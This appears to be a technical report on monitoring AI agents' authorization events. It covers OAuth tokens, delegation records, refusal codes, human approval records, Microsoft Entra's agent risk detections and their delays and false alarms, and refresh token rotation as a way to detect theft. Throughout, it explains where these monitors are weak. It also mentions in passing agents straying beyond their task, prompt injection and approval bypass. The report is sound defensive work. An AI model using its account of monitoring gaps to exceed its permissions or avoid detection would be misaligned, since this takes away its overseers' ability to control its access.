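# Monitoring the authorization events of AI agents

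## What an authorization event is and how AI agents get access

Authorization is the part of computer security that determines what a person or program may do on a system. An authorization event is one logged decision, which may be a grant or refusal of access, the issue, renewal or revocation of a credential, a change in permissions, or a person's approval of an action. AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out by calling other software. They produce authorization events, as ordinary software long has, and security teams want to check these records for signs that someone has stolen an agent's credentials, that an agent still has access it no longer needs, or that it is trying to do more than its owner allowed.

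How far the records support that kind of reading depends a good deal on how the agent got its access. For example, an employee might ask an agent to summarise last quarter's sales when the sales data is in a separate service that the agent can't yet access.

### From consent to the first request

A crude way to give an agent access is to hand it the user's password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) lists the problems with this: the program has to store the password, typically in readable form; it gets far more access than the job needs; and the user cannot cut off one program without changing the password, which cuts off all of them. OAuth is a standard that instead gives the program its own credential, with limits on what it can access and for how long. Version 2.1 was still a draft in October 2026. It would replace the version set out in *OAuth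 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) and keeps the same basic design.

OAuth has four roles. In the example the employee is the "resource owner", the agent is the "client", and the sales service is the "resource server". An "authorization server", which the sales service or some other party may run, issues the credentials. The agent then gets its access like this:

1. The agent sends the employee's browser to the authorization server, along with the scope it wants. A scope is a named set of permissions. Each authorization server makes up its own names; suppose this one is `sales.read`.
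2. The employee logs in there and sees a consent screen, which names the agent and the permissions. She accepts. The agent never handles her password.
3. The authorization server passes the agent a temporary code, and the agent trades the code for an access token, a short-lived credential that it will present with each request. The server may add a refresh token, which usually lasts longer.
4. The agent asks the sales service for the records and presents the access token.
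5. The sales service checks the token and its scope, then returns the records or refuses.
6. When the access token expires (after an hour, in the draft's own example), the agent sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token. The employee need not be there.

The authorization server can log the consent, the tokens it issues and their renewals. The sales service can log the requests it receives and its responses. If different companies run the two servers, each has only part of the history, and somebody has to combine the logs to see the full sequence of events.

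A successful request in the sales service's log is also weak evidence that the agent should still have access. As Hardt and colleagues explain, the authorization server evaluates policy only when it creates a new access token; after that, the sales service need only validate the token. So if the employee moved to another department twenty minutes ago, the agent's token may keep working until it expires. A token that still works after the task, owner or permission behind it has ended is called a stale token, and its requests appear in the log as ordinary successes. Some services check each token with the authorization server when it arrives, which can shorten the time a stale token keeps working.

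A grant does not always mean that a person saw a consent prompt. The authorization server may ask the owner or establish approval "via other means", and it may skip the prompt for a program the owner has authorized before. A program can also obtain tokens under an arrangement that somebody made in advance, with no person involved in the exchange. If a log records all of these cases only as "granted", it omits how access was approved, which an investigator would want to know.

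The authorization server may grant a narrower scope than the agent requested, and it must tell the agent when the two differ. A refresh token can only be used to get tokens with the same scope or a narrower one. (Some servers also replace the refresh token each time it is used, which is called rotation.) To get a wider scope, the agent must request a new authorization, sometimes because the service has prompted it to. Engineers call this a step-up request.

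### Whose account the agent uses

Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorization determines what they may do. OAuth covers only authorization, though people often use it as if it did both. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates the two terms because they correspond to different failures. For example, an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request.

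In the example, the employee authenticates when she logs in. The agent authenticates when it trades in its code, if it has its own credentials, which not every client does. The sales service usually doesn't authenticate anyone in any strong sense, because it receives a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it (Jones and Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*). A successful request therefore shows that somebody presented a working token, but not that the agent did. Hardt and colleagues recommend techniques that tie a token to one sender by making the sender prove that it knows a secret, but a service can follow the draft without them.

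Many agents act under their owner's account, so the log may name the owner for something the agent did. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for digital identity), says that services often log an agent's call on a user's behalf in a way that can't be distinguished from the user's own action. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* uses nearly the same case as the one here, an agent that pulls the sales pipeline from Salesforce and summarises it. Auth0 sells login and access control software, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but the point follows from how the tokens work. If the log shows the employee reading 3,000 records at two in the afternoon, it could have been her, the agent, or somebody who had copied the token.

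The alternative is an agent identity, an account that belongs to one agent and is separate from the account of the person it acts for. The security team can then disable the agent without locking the employee out, and can study its behaviour separately from hers. South reports that identity vendors, including Microsoft and Okta, have begun to sell such accounts, and worries that they will not work with one another. An agent identity alone creates the reverse problem, because a record that names only the agent omits the employee whose authority it was using, so the record needs to name both. South also notes that one agent may switch between working independently and working for a user.

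Every OAuth client has a client identifier, but it often doesn't identify the program that was running at the time of a request. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a proposal for extending the standard, gives two reasons. The identifier belongs to a registration, and a single registration can cover many agents. Requests may also pass through intermediary services.

### Recording who acted for whom

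The best-established remedy is an extension to OAuth that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues set out in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known by its number, RFC 8693. A program hands the authorization server one token and receives another that suits a particular service. The specification separates two arrangements. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the employee, and as far as the sales service can tell it is dealing with her. Under delegation the agent keeps its own identity, and the token carries both parties. For the sales summary, the readable part of such a token might look like this:

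```json
{
  "aud": "https://sales.example.com",
  "sub": "employee@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "sales-summary-agent" },
  "scope": "sales.read"
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the subject, here the employee whose authority the token represents. The `act` field identifies the actor, here the agent using that authority. The `aud` field identifies the service that should accept the token. If the sales service logs the subject and actor, anyone reading the entry later can see that the agent read the records on the employee's behalf.

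The actor field can also hold a chain of actors. Suppose the sales agent passes part of the job to a charting agent, which needs to fetch some figures itself. The new token can name the charting agent as the current actor, with the sales agent nested inside as an earlier one. Jones and colleagues require a service to base its access decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are included for information, which helps in reconstructing what happened, and the service may not refuse a request because of them.

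For an investigator, an earlier actor's name in a token is a decent lead but not much more. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but sets no common rules for preserving or validating the chain over successive exchanges. McGuinness adds that the presence of earlier actors' names in a re-issued token doesn't mean the server that re-issued it has independently authenticated them. Both documents are drafts that propose fixes, and this limit will remain until something like those fixes is in wide use.

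The token may also lack an actor. The authorization server decides whether to issue a token that names both the employee and the agent. If the request includes the employee's token but not one for the agent, delegation is impossible and the result is impersonation, so the log again shows only the employee.

Token exchange is a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. Jones and colleagues write that passing a revocation on to the new token may be desirable, but whether this happens depends on the implementation. So the employee could withdraw her consent from the sales agent while the charting agent's token keeps working until it expires, and nothing in the charting agent's log entries would look wrong.

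### The refusals a log can hold

A failed authorization is a request that a server refuses because the token is invalid or lacks the needed permission. Jones and Hardt define the two refusals the sales service would return, and Hardt and colleagues define the one that arises at renewal. The numbers for these refusals are standard HTTP status codes.

| Refusal | Server that returns it | Meaning | An innocent cause in the example |
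|---|---|---|---|
| 401 `invalid_token` | Sales service | The access token is expired, revoked, malformed or otherwise invalid | The hour ran out while the agent was still reading |
| 403 `insufficient_scope` | Sales service | The request needs more permission than the token carries | The agent tried to correct a typing error in a record it may only read |
| 400 `invalid_grant` | Authorization server | The refresh token is invalid, expired or revoked, or belongs to another client | The employee disconnected the agent last week |

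Most 401s are routine. In OAuth's normal renewal sequence, the token expires, the service refuses the next request with a 401, and the program renews the token and continues. An agent that works for eight hours on one-hour tokens without tracking their expiry will get about seven refusals even when nothing is wrong. But `invalid_token` covers revoked tokens as well as expired ones, and a request with a revoked token might come from a forgotten background job or from a person who was never supposed to have the token. The service doesn't have to explain the refusal in its reply, so it should record the specific cause in its own log.

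A 403 comes closest to recording an attempt to act outside approved scope, because it means the token is valid but lacks the required permission. It doesn't show why the agent made the attempt. The model may have chosen the wrong tool, the employee may have asked for something her consent didn't cover, or text planted in a document may have steered the agent (prompt injection). The authorization server returns a similar error, `invalid_scope`, when a token request exceeds the scope the owner granted. A team that collects only the sales service's log will never see that error.

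The `invalid_grant` error covers an even wider range of events. Servers return it when a refresh token has expired or become invalid, which can happen at any time and which every client has to be ready for. They also return it when one client tries to use a refresh token issued to another, which is far more worrying. An alert based on the code alone would not distinguish a disconnected agent from a possible theft.

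Comparing these counts across services also requires care, because services don't have to follow the recommended matching of 401 and 403 to the two errors, and a request with no credentials should get no error code. Every refusal in the table depends on a problem with the token or its scope, so a thief who holds a valid token and stays within its permissions gets the same responses as the agent would.

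### Approval by a person

Some actions need a person's decision even when the agent's token permits them. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a grant, which delegates part of the user's authority to the agent for a task, from an approval, which is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation or of an expansion of the grant. The employee's initial consent was a grant. If the agent now tries to export the customer list and attach it to the summary, her company may well want her to approve that separately.

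Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a procedure related to OAuth, handles this. The agent's software asks the authorization server for the export permission and can include a short message describing the action. The server then prompts the employee, for instance on her phone. If she accepts, the agent receives a token that allows the export. If she declines or doesn't respond in time, it receives an error. Auth0 says its logs show these requests as initiated, then pending, and finally approved, denied or expired. An approval is thus another authorization decision in the same chain as consent, token issue and request, but made by a person rather than determined by a policy. If the agent's own program shows the prompt instead, the authorization server may have no record of it, so that program has to log the approval.

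An approval record shows that somebody accepted a particular request at a particular time, but not that they read it. South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply, and to start approving by reflex. Blind approval, which is acceptance without the attention needed to notice that a request is dangerous, leaves the same entry as careful approval. Approval bypass, where an action that required a human decision runs without a valid one, may leave no approval entry, and can then be found only by comparing the approval records with the actions that ran.

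An approval can also stop being valid before the agent acts on it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a queued message that should no longer go out because the contact has changed or the person has withdrawn the approval. If the employee approves the export on Monday and the agent performs it on Thursday, an investigator needs to find the approval and check that it was still valid on Thursday.

### What a useful record contains

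Surapani and colleagues argue that asking which credential an agent used is too narrow a question. A reviewer also needs to know whose authority the agent exercised, for what task, through which chain of delegation, against which service and under what limits. Ten fields go most of the way. Here they are in one invented record, from a moment when the agent asked for permission to read and export:

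```text
time:             2026-10-06T14:02:11Z
agent:            sales-summary-agent
person:           employee@example.com
task:             run-7f31, summarise Q3 sales
resource:         https://sales.example.com
scope requested:  sales.read sales.export
scope granted:    sales.read
decision:         granted in part
reason:           person declined export
approval id:      apr-0118
```

If the log recorded only the scope granted and the decision "granted", this would look like an ordinary grant of read access, and there would be no record of the attempt to get export rights. The reason matters because, as with the refusals above, the same outcome can have causes that call for different responses. The approval identifier links to the prompt the employee saw and her answer. This field stays empty when an action needs no human decision, so the log also needs to mark which actions do need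 one.

The token's actor and subject fields can identify the agent and the person, but the basic OAuth exchange has no such standard source for the task. Auth0 recommends giving each run of an agent a stable identifier and carrying it through the approval request, the company's internal logs and the calls to outside services. Without that identifier, an analyst who finds a request for customer addresses can't tell whether it belonged to the sales summary or to something nobody asked for. Even with it, the task is still the least definite of the ten fields. South observes that a button click in ordinary software is a clear, auditable expression of intent, whereas an agent has to work out what it may do from free text, documents or a recording. Someone has to judge, for example, whether "Summarise Q3 sales" allows the agent to open the customers' complaint files.

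The record should not include the token itself, because a log of working bearer tokens would be a target for theft. Jones and Hardt advise against putting tokens in web addresses, partly because servers are very likely to log the addresses.

### Denominators and baselines

Suppose the team now counts its records and finds that the agent was refused 40 times yesterday. If the agent made only 50 requests, 80 percent were refused, and something is broken or somebody is probing. The same count out of 40,000 requests is 0.1 percent, perhaps caused by a few expired tokens. The team needs the total number of attempts to interpret the refusals, so it should be able to count successes too, which it can't do if the log discards them to save space.

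The refusal rate also depends on the denominator. Suppose the agent ran ten tasks and made 1,000 requests, and in one task it asked 200 times for a table it had no permission to read. Then 20 percent of its requests failed, but only one task in ten met a refusal, and all 200 failures had the same cause. Approval rates are ambiguous in the same way, since the denominator can be the requests that a person saw or the actions that needed a decision.

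A rate has to be compared with a baseline, which is the agent's usual pattern of access, including which services it calls, with what scopes, at what hours, and how often it is refused. Auth0 gives repeated token renewals at unusual hours as a sign worth checking, and lists a loop, an overly broad integration and a compromised workflow as possible explanations. This is sensible, but Auth0 gives no figures on how often each is the cause. "Unusual" also has to mean unusual for that agent, since one that compiles reports overnight will routinely renew its tokens at three in the morning. A baseline also requires the agent to have its own identity, because the access pattern of an agent working under an employee's account is partly the employee's.

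A baseline of normal behaviour is easier to set for older software than for agents. A script that builds the nightly sales report calls the same few addresses in the same order, so a call to a new one is worth checking. Zhou and Zhang say the difference is where the control flow comes from. Conventional systems have it fixed in code, while an agent assembles it during the run from its instructions and what it has found so far. Asked twice for the same summary, an agent may read regional tables one day and search account notes the next. It may also repeat an operation when it can't tell whether the earlier attempt worked, or try another route after a refusal. A new resource or a burst of refusals is therefore weaker evidence of trouble in an agent than in a script. If the team widens the baseline to allow for this variety, more of an intruder's activity will look normal. A change of model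 can also shift the pattern overnight. South wants an agent's identity to include its model and version so that services can judge risk, and an analyst could use the same details to check whether odd behaviour began with an upgrade.

Thresholds tuned on people also fit agents poorly. The employee might open thirty sales records in fifteen minutes. Her agent can read thousands in that time, at any hour, so a limit set for her would trigger alerts during the agent's ordinary work. If the team raises the limit to stop these false alarms, a thief who has the agent's token can copy records at the agent's usual pace and stay under it. An access token typically lasts an hour, which is long enough to copy much of a sales database, so how soon someone reviews the events matters as well as what they contain.

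## Failed access attempts in Microsoft's risk detection for agents

Many organisations use Microsoft Entra ID to manage their accounts and logins. In OAuth terms, it is the authorization server for the services they connect to it. Its Entra ID Protection component looks for accounts that somebody may have taken over, and now covers agents that have their own identities in Entra. Failed authorizations are among the signs it checks for, so it is a good case for judging how much warning a refusal gives of a takeover.

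### What the system looks for

According to Microsoft, the system establishes a baseline of each agent's normal activity and monitors for departures from it. Four of its detections are most relevant here. For agents, a "sign-in" usually means that a program obtains a token without anyone typing a password.

| Detection | What happened | What Microsoft suspects | An innocent cause in the sales example |
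|---|---|---|---|
| Failed access attempt | The agent tried and failed to reach a resource it has no authorization for | Somebody is trying the agent's token on other resources | The employee asked for a figure that only the finance system holds |
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targeted a resource it doesn't usually access | An attacker wants sensitive resources outside the agent's purpose | The company moved its regional sales data to a new service |
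| Sign-in spike | The agent signed in more often than usual | An attacker is using automation or a toolkit | The quarter ended and ten managers want summaries |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signed in for a person whose account looks compromised | An attacker is exploiting the agent through that person's credentials | The employee logged in from a hotel abroad |

The other two detections are an administrator's confirmation that an agent is compromised and a match with attack patterns that Microsoft knows from elsewhere. Detections contribute to a risk level of low, medium or high, which Microsoft describes as the likelihood that the agent is compromised. A single risk event puts an agent on the Risky Agents report, the list administrators work from. The table of agent detections doesn't show what risk level a failed access attempt produces.

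It also doesn't specify how long the system needs to learn a baseline. The closest published figure is for workload identities, the accounts that ordinary programs use. Microsoft's *Implement security for workload identities* gives a learning period of between 2 and 60 days for these accounts, after which the system compares properties such as the network address, the target resource and the user agent (the software that identifies itself in the request). Agent identities derive from the same kind of account, so the method may be similar, but that is a guess. If it is right, an agent launched yesterday has no baseline, and one that runs once a quarter gives the system little to learn from. If a thief is already active during the learning period, the system could also learn to treat the thief's activity as normal.

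Entra's role as authorization server determines which refusals it can detect. Each access token it issues is for one resource, according to Microsoft's account of access policies. An agent that has a token for sales data therefore needs to request another for payroll data, and Entra has a record of that request. But if the agent tries to edit a sales record it may only read, the sales service refuses it, and Microsoft's description of the failed access detection doesn't specify whether such refusals count. Requests made with an API key (a fixed secret that a program sends with its requests) bypass Entra's token system, as do denials by a classifier that stops an agent's action before any request goes out.

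### What the delay costs

Microsoft's documentation of May 2026 marks all the agent detections "offline", meaning the system calculates the risk after the sign-in. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a running list of changes to the documentation, shows no change to this as of early November 2026, though such a list can miss changes. According to Microsoft's general guide to risk detections, offline detections take up to 48 hours to appear in the reports, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for real-time ones. That guide is mostly about people's accounts, and there is no separate figure for agents.

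If someone steals an agent's credentials at 9 a.m. on Monday and immediately makes a request that is refused, the alert may not appear until 9 a.m. on Wednesday. If the agent can read 3,000 sales records every fifteen minutes, the thief could read 576,000 in those 48 hours. The alert would still help to work out what the thief took and to stop further copying, but it would come too late to prevent most of the loss.

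Once an agent is flagged, a policy must still block it. Entra's policy engine, Conditional Access, decides on access when Entra issues or refreshes a token, so a flagged agent may still hold a token issued earlier, though some resources support near-real-time enforcement for specific events. With one-hour tokens this adds at most an hour, which is small next to the two days that detection can take. The larger danger is that no policy acts on the risk level. Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* warns that a compromised agent can then keep its access indefinitely after the system has flagged it. A policy that Microsoft manages blocks high-risk agents automatically, and the guide tells administrators to check that it is on. The guide also describes blocking agents "before they can complete an attack", which is hard to reconcile with detections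 that can take 48 hours.

Conditional Access policies aimed at agent identities also don't apply when an agent acts on behalf of a user, because the user is then the subject of the token. This is the most common arrangement, and the sales agent in the running example uses it. That agent could therefore appear in the Risky Agents report and keep getting tokens unless a policy covering the employee stops it or an administrator disables the agent manually.

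Microsoft announced Dynamic Agent Risk on 19 October 2026. It combines signals from identity, data, devices, networks and the agent's own activity, and updates continuously while the agent works, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (2026). If it performs as described, it would remove much of the delay of offline detection. The article gives no response times or error rates, and it doesn't say that the existing detections have stopped running offline.

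### Five explanations of a refusal

Microsoft interprets a failed access attempt as a possible sign that an attacker is trying the agent's token on a resource it doesn't cover. There are at least four other explanations. The patterns below are inferred from how each cause works, not measured.

| Cause | New resources | Repetition | Timing | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen token tried elsewhere | Many, often unrelated to one another | Few tries at each | No link to a policy change or to the agent's own runs | Reads or copies data wherever an attempt succeeds |
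| Agent exceeding its task | One or a few, connected to something it read or heard from the user | Several tries, by different routes | Partway through a run | Looks for another way in, or asks for wider scope |
| Removed permission | None, since the same access used to work | The same call, failing every time | Starts just after the change | Retries or gives up, and the job stays undone |
| Misconfiguration | One or a few that have never worked | The same call and the same error in every run | Starts at launch or after an update | Fails the same way until somebody fixes the setup |
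| Ordinary exploration | A few, close to the task | One try at each | Often early in a run | Moves on and finishes with resources it may use |

An alert that gives only the total number of refusals is not much help, because the same total can have very different causes. An agent might be refused 40 times in a day. If all 40 refusals are for the sales service, which the agent has used for months, and the first came five minutes after an administrator edited its permissions, the edit is almost certainly the cause. If they cover 38 services, including payroll and the source code, someone should investigate without waiting for the next report. If they all come from one table that the agent has never managed to open, they look like a setup error or an agent that keeps retrying when it should stop.

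Removed permissions can be hard to recognise, because the change may be automatic or may have happened in another company. Entra has a preview policy that notifies an agent's owner after 60 days of inactivity and disables the agent after 90. An agent that runs once a quarter could reach that limit just before its next run, and its access attempts would then fail on every resource at once with no attacker involved. Entra also keeps risk detections for only 90 days, so unless the team exports them, it may have none from the previous quarter's run for comparison. A software company may also disable a blueprint, the template from which it creates agent identities. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* notes that this can make related agents fail in other organisations, whose own change logs would not show the cause.

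Misconfiguration often produces a recognizable error code. For example, an agent identity in Entra can't open a consent screen for a user, so somebody has to authorize the permissions beforehand. An agent that tries to open one always gets the error AADSTS82014, which is enough to identify the fault in the agent's design.

Refusals caused by the organisation's own policies also need to be separated from other failed attempts. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)*, when Conditional Access blocks an ordinary program's request for a token, Entra records the failure and its reason in the sign-in log. If Entra does the same for agents, a risky agent that is blocked by a policy and retries 300 times overnight will add 300 refusals to the log. Those refusals result from the alert that first marked the agent as risky, so treating them as new evidence of compromise would count the same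 suspicion twice.

It is hardest to distinguish someone using stolen credentials from an agent that has strayed from its task, since both produce refusals at new resources. Resource counts help only when the numbers are extreme. A better test is to compare Entra's sign-in log with the log of the agent's own run. If Entra shows a request for a payroll token at 14:02 and the run log shows the agent calling the payroll tool at the same time, the agent made the request, and the next step is to find out what prompted it, possibly an instruction planted in a document. If the run log shows nothing then, somebody else probably has the credentials. This test depends on the agent's software keeping an accurate and complete log, and on the two logs sharing a task identifier or at least having accurate timestamps.

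### Why most alerts could be false

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe Microsoft's product. The unit is the agent-day, one agent working for one day. Suppose that an attacker controls the agent on one agent-day in 10,000, that the detector raises an alert on 90 percent of those days, and that it also raises one on 1 percent of the clean days. The share of alerts that are true is then:

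```text
share true = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

p = 0.0001   compromised agent-days
d = 0.90     detection rate
f = 0.01     false-alarm rate
```

At these rates, 100 out of a million agent-days would be compromised, and the detector would catch 90 of them. The 999,900 clean agent-days would produce 9,999 false alarms, so about 0.9 percent of the 10,089 alerts would be true. A company with 1,000 agents would get roughly ten alerts a day and a true one about every eleven days. Help Net Security reports that, in Microsoft's October announcement, a company security executive said Microsoft already operates in a world of "hundreds of thousands of agents". With 100,000 agents, the same rates would give about 1,000 alerts a day, nine of them true.

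Improving the detection rate hardly changes the share of alerts that are true. Catching all 100 compromised days would raise it only from 0.9 to 1.0 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to about 8 percent, as would a tenfold increase in compromised days. An alert therefore deserves more belief where compromise is more likely, such as when an agent handles documents from strangers or its vendor has just reported a breach.

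Another way to cut false alarms is to require a second signal before anybody acts. Suppose the first signal catches 90 out of 100 compromised days, and the second is present on 90 percent of those. The team then gets 81 true alerts and misses 19 compromised days instead of 10. The reduction in false alarms depends on how often the second signal is also present during a false alarm.

| Second signal appears on | Alerts per million agent-days | True alerts | Share true |
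|---|---|---|---|
| No second signal required | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 1% of false alarms (fully independent) | 181 | 81 | 45% |
| 5% of false alarms | 581 | 81 | 14% |
| 20% of false alarms | 2,081 | 81 | 3.9% |

Two signals are unlikely to be fully independent. Failed access attempts and unfamiliar resource access provide weak support for each other, because one innocent event can trigger both. If the employee asks for a finance figure, the agent goes to a system it has never used and has no permission to access, which may trigger both detections. The same new task may also cause a sign-in spike. A malware alert on the machine that runs the agent would be a better second signal, since a change of task doesn't cause malware.

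Microsoft applies this reasoning to people's accounts. Its article *Unified risk signals in Microsoft Entra ID Protection* (2026) describes a system that can combine several low or medium signals into a high risk level. Previously, lesser alerts alone could not do this, however many there were. The system gives weight to alerts that come close together, cover several stages of an attack and come from different products. In one example, an anomalous token and a suspicious OAuth application are each medium risk but together count as high. The article says that varied alerts make a false positive unlikely, but it gives no figures. It does not cover agents, though Dynamic Agent Risk looks like the same idea applied to them.

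Microsoft's documentation gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for any of the agent detections, and no outside test of them has turned up. It describes accuracy only in qualitative terms. High risk, for instance, means that Microsoft is "highly confident" that the account is compromised. For people's accounts, Microsoft says it accepts more noise from its anomalous-token detection to catch replayed tokens that it might otherwise miss. That trade-off is reasonable for people's accounts but may not be for agents, because a false alarm about an agent does more harm.

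A person who triggers a false alarm can usually clear it in a few seconds by confirming the login on a phone. Agents can't do this, and Microsoft's *Design Conditional Access Posture for Agents* says that the only risk-based control Conditional Access can apply to an agent identity is to block it. In the illustration, a company with 1,000 agents that blocked on any single alert would stop about ten working agents a day. Microsoft's deployment guide says that "legitimate agents are unaffected" by the risk policy, which is true only if the detections make no mistakes at the risk level that triggers a block. The guide also recommends a better approach, which is to run the policy in report-only mode first and see which agents it would have blocked. The tools that Microsoft announced in October would also allow a milder response, such as letting an expense agent keep reviewing claims but removing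 its permission to approve them.

A flood of false alarms also affects later detection. An administrator can clear an alert with "Confirm safe", which marks it as a false positive so that the system avoids flagging similar activity, or with "Dismiss risk", which closes the alert but lets the system keep flagging such activity. An administrator with a thousand alerts, nearly all false, will be tempted to confirm them as safe in bulk. If the batch includes one of the nine true alerts, the system will then avoid flagging activity like the intruder's.

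### When few refusals means too much access

All of this assumes that a compromised or straying agent will be refused access, which depends on its permissions. Suppose two agents each make 1,000 requests, 50 of which have nothing to do with the agent's task. The first agent can read only what it needs, so it gets 50 refusals, a rate of 5 percent. The second can read everything in the company, so it gets none. The second agent's log looks healthier, even though that agent opened 50 things it didn't need and a thief with its credentials could open many more.

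The second agent is probably not unusual. Microsoft says in its security recommendations for AI that agents often accumulate broad permissions, and that Entra allows every token request from an agent unless the organisation has a policy that blocks unapproved agents. Broad permissions make the 90 percent detection rate in the calculation meaningless for a detector that relies on refusals, since it can detect almost nothing on an agent that is never refused. Unfamiliar resource access works better for such agents because it compares a request with the agent's usual activity, not its permissions. It would still miss an agent, or a thief, taking far more than usual from a resource that the agent uses every day.

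A refusal rate is therefore of little use without a measure of how much the agent is allowed to do. One simple measure is the share of its permissions that it has used in the past 90 days. An agent that has used 6 of its 60 permissions could depart a long way from its usual behaviour without being refused. Entra's new Drift Detection function can help, but only with excess permissions that the organisation didn't intend to give. Gerke's *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle* explains that it produces daily reports on differences between intended and actual permissions, listing missing permissions as well as excessive ones.

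A target for fewer failed requests can make the problem worse, because the quickest way to meet it is to give the agents more access. Doing so also removes the evidence that an agent was trying things it shouldn't.

Narrower permissions make refusals more likely. Microsoft's new Dynamic Permissions would give an agent only the authority that an approved task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts. Help Net Security notes that an agent could still meet a malicious instruction in a document and attempt something outside its task. That attempt would be more likely to end in a refusal that somebody can investigate. Refusals will also rise when a team first cuts an agent's permissions, because the agent will keep trying things it was previously allowed to do. The team should record the date of the cut and expect extra refusals for a few days.

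## What refresh token renewal reveals about theft and stale access

The services an agent uses may never refuse a thief who stays within the agent's permissions. But access tokens often expire within about an hour, and a thief who wants to stay longer has to exchange the refresh token at the authorization server for a new access token. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains how the server can use that exchange to detect a theft. The document, RFC 9700, is the OAuth security guidance from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the standard. It calls refresh tokens an attractive target because each one carries all the access that the owner granted to a program.

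### Rotation and the second use of a token

Under rotation, the server replaces the refresh token at every renewal:

1. The agent presents its refresh token, R1.
2. The server returns a new access token and a new refresh token, R2.
3. The server invalidates R1 but keeps a record that R2 descends from it.
4. At the next renewal the agent presents R2 and receives R3, and so on.

A properly working agent has no reason to present R1 again. If the server receives R1 a second time, two parties may well hold a copy. The server can't tell which one is the thief, so it revokes the newest refresh token as well, and the employee has to authorize the agent again.

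Hardt mentioned rotation in 2012 as one thing a server could do. Lodderstedt and colleagues now require either rotation or sender-constrained tokens (explained below) for public clients, which are programs that can't keep a secret, such as an agent installed on a laptop. The requirement doesn't cover confidential clients, which authenticate with their own credentials when they renew. A thief would need those credentials as well as the token. An agent on a company server is usually a confidential client, so a team shouldn't assume that its server-based agents have reuse detection.

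Suppose the employee gives consent at 9:00, access tokens last an hour, and a thief copies R1 at 9:10. If the thief renews before the agent does, the authorization server's log looks like this:

| Time | What happens | What the server logs |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | The thief presents R1 and gets access token A2 and refresh token R2 | A successful renewal |
| 10:00 | The agent's first access token expires, and it presents R1 | Reuse of an old token; the server refuses the agent and revokes R2 |
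| 10:15 | A2 expires, and the thief presents R2 | A refusal |

If the agent renews first, the thief gets nothing from the refresh token:

| Time | What happens | What the server logs |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent presents R1 and gets A2 and R2 | A successful renewal |
| 10:20 | The thief presents R1 | Reuse of an old token; the server refuses the thief and revokes R2 |
| 11:00 | A2 expires, and the agent presents R2 | A refusal |

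Both logs contain a success, a reuse alert and a refusal, in that order, although the thief had an hour of access in one case and none in the other. When the thief renews first, the agent presents the old token, so the alert shows the agent's network address. An analyst who blocked that address would stop the agent and learn nothing about the thief, whose address is in the successful renewal 45 minutes earlier. The analyst therefore needs to compare the record of every use of R1 with the log of the agent's own run.

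Auth0's *Refresh Token Rotation* covers both orders. In each, Auth0 revokes the whole "token family", which is every refresh token descended from the original, and logs the failed exchange under the code `ferrt`. Okta, Auth0's parent company, logs reuse under event names ending in `detect_reuse` and also invalidates every access token issued since the user logged in. That should cut off the thief sooner at services that check each token with Okta. A service that validates tokens itself would probably keep accepting A2 until 10:15.

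Rotation exposes a thief sooner when the agent renews more often. If the agent works continuously with one-hour tokens, it will renew within an hour of the theft. The thief's last access token may work for up to an hour after that, so the thief could have access for about two hours in all. An agent that runs monthly might not renew for weeks. Auth0's *Configure Refresh Token Rotation* gives refresh tokens a default life of 30 days, which rotation does not extend, so by default the thief could keep renewing for at most 30 days. The customer can raise that limit to a year.

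If the agent never renews its token again, the server has no second use to detect. For example, if the company retires the sales agent but forgets to revoke its token, a thief with a copy can keep renewing it successfully. Auth0's *Refresh Token Security* acknowledges this gap and recommends checking successful renewals too, by counting the network addresses and the kinds of client software that use each token family. This should work well for an agent that always runs on one company server, because the team can list the permitted addresses, but less well for one that starts on a different cloud machine every night. Auth0 advises customers to run these queries without thresholds for a while to learn what is normal, and gives no error rates.

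A thief who takes only an access token doesn't need to contact the authorization server, so refresh token rotation can't expose the theft. Stolen tokens can also work without ever being refused, as those taken from the sales chat tool Drift in 2025 did.

### False alarms and grace periods

Agents can easily trigger reuse detection by accident. Suppose the sales agent starts eight workers to read eight regional tables, and all of them share R1. When their access token expires, the first worker renews it with R1, and a second later another worker presents R1 too. The server treats this as theft and revokes the token family. All eight workers stop when their access tokens run out. If the job runs at three in the morning, the employee may not authorize it again until she gets to work.

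A lost reply has the same effect. The agent sends R1 and the server issues R2, but the connection drops before R2 arrives, so the agent tries again with R1. Auth0 says the most common cause of false alarms is misconfiguration, including programs that store old tokens or send several renewals at once. It is describing applications in general and gives no figures. Agents that split their work into parallel processes probably send simultaneous renewals more often.

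The details of the two uses can help separate these cases. Workers in a race usually present the token within a second or two of each other, just as the access token expires, and often from the same address. After a lost reply, nobody uses the new tokens from the first exchange. If a thief renews first, someone normally does use them, so a record of A2 at the sales service from an address that isn't the agent's would be strong evidence of theft. To find that record, the team needs an identifier for each token in both logs, but not the token itself.

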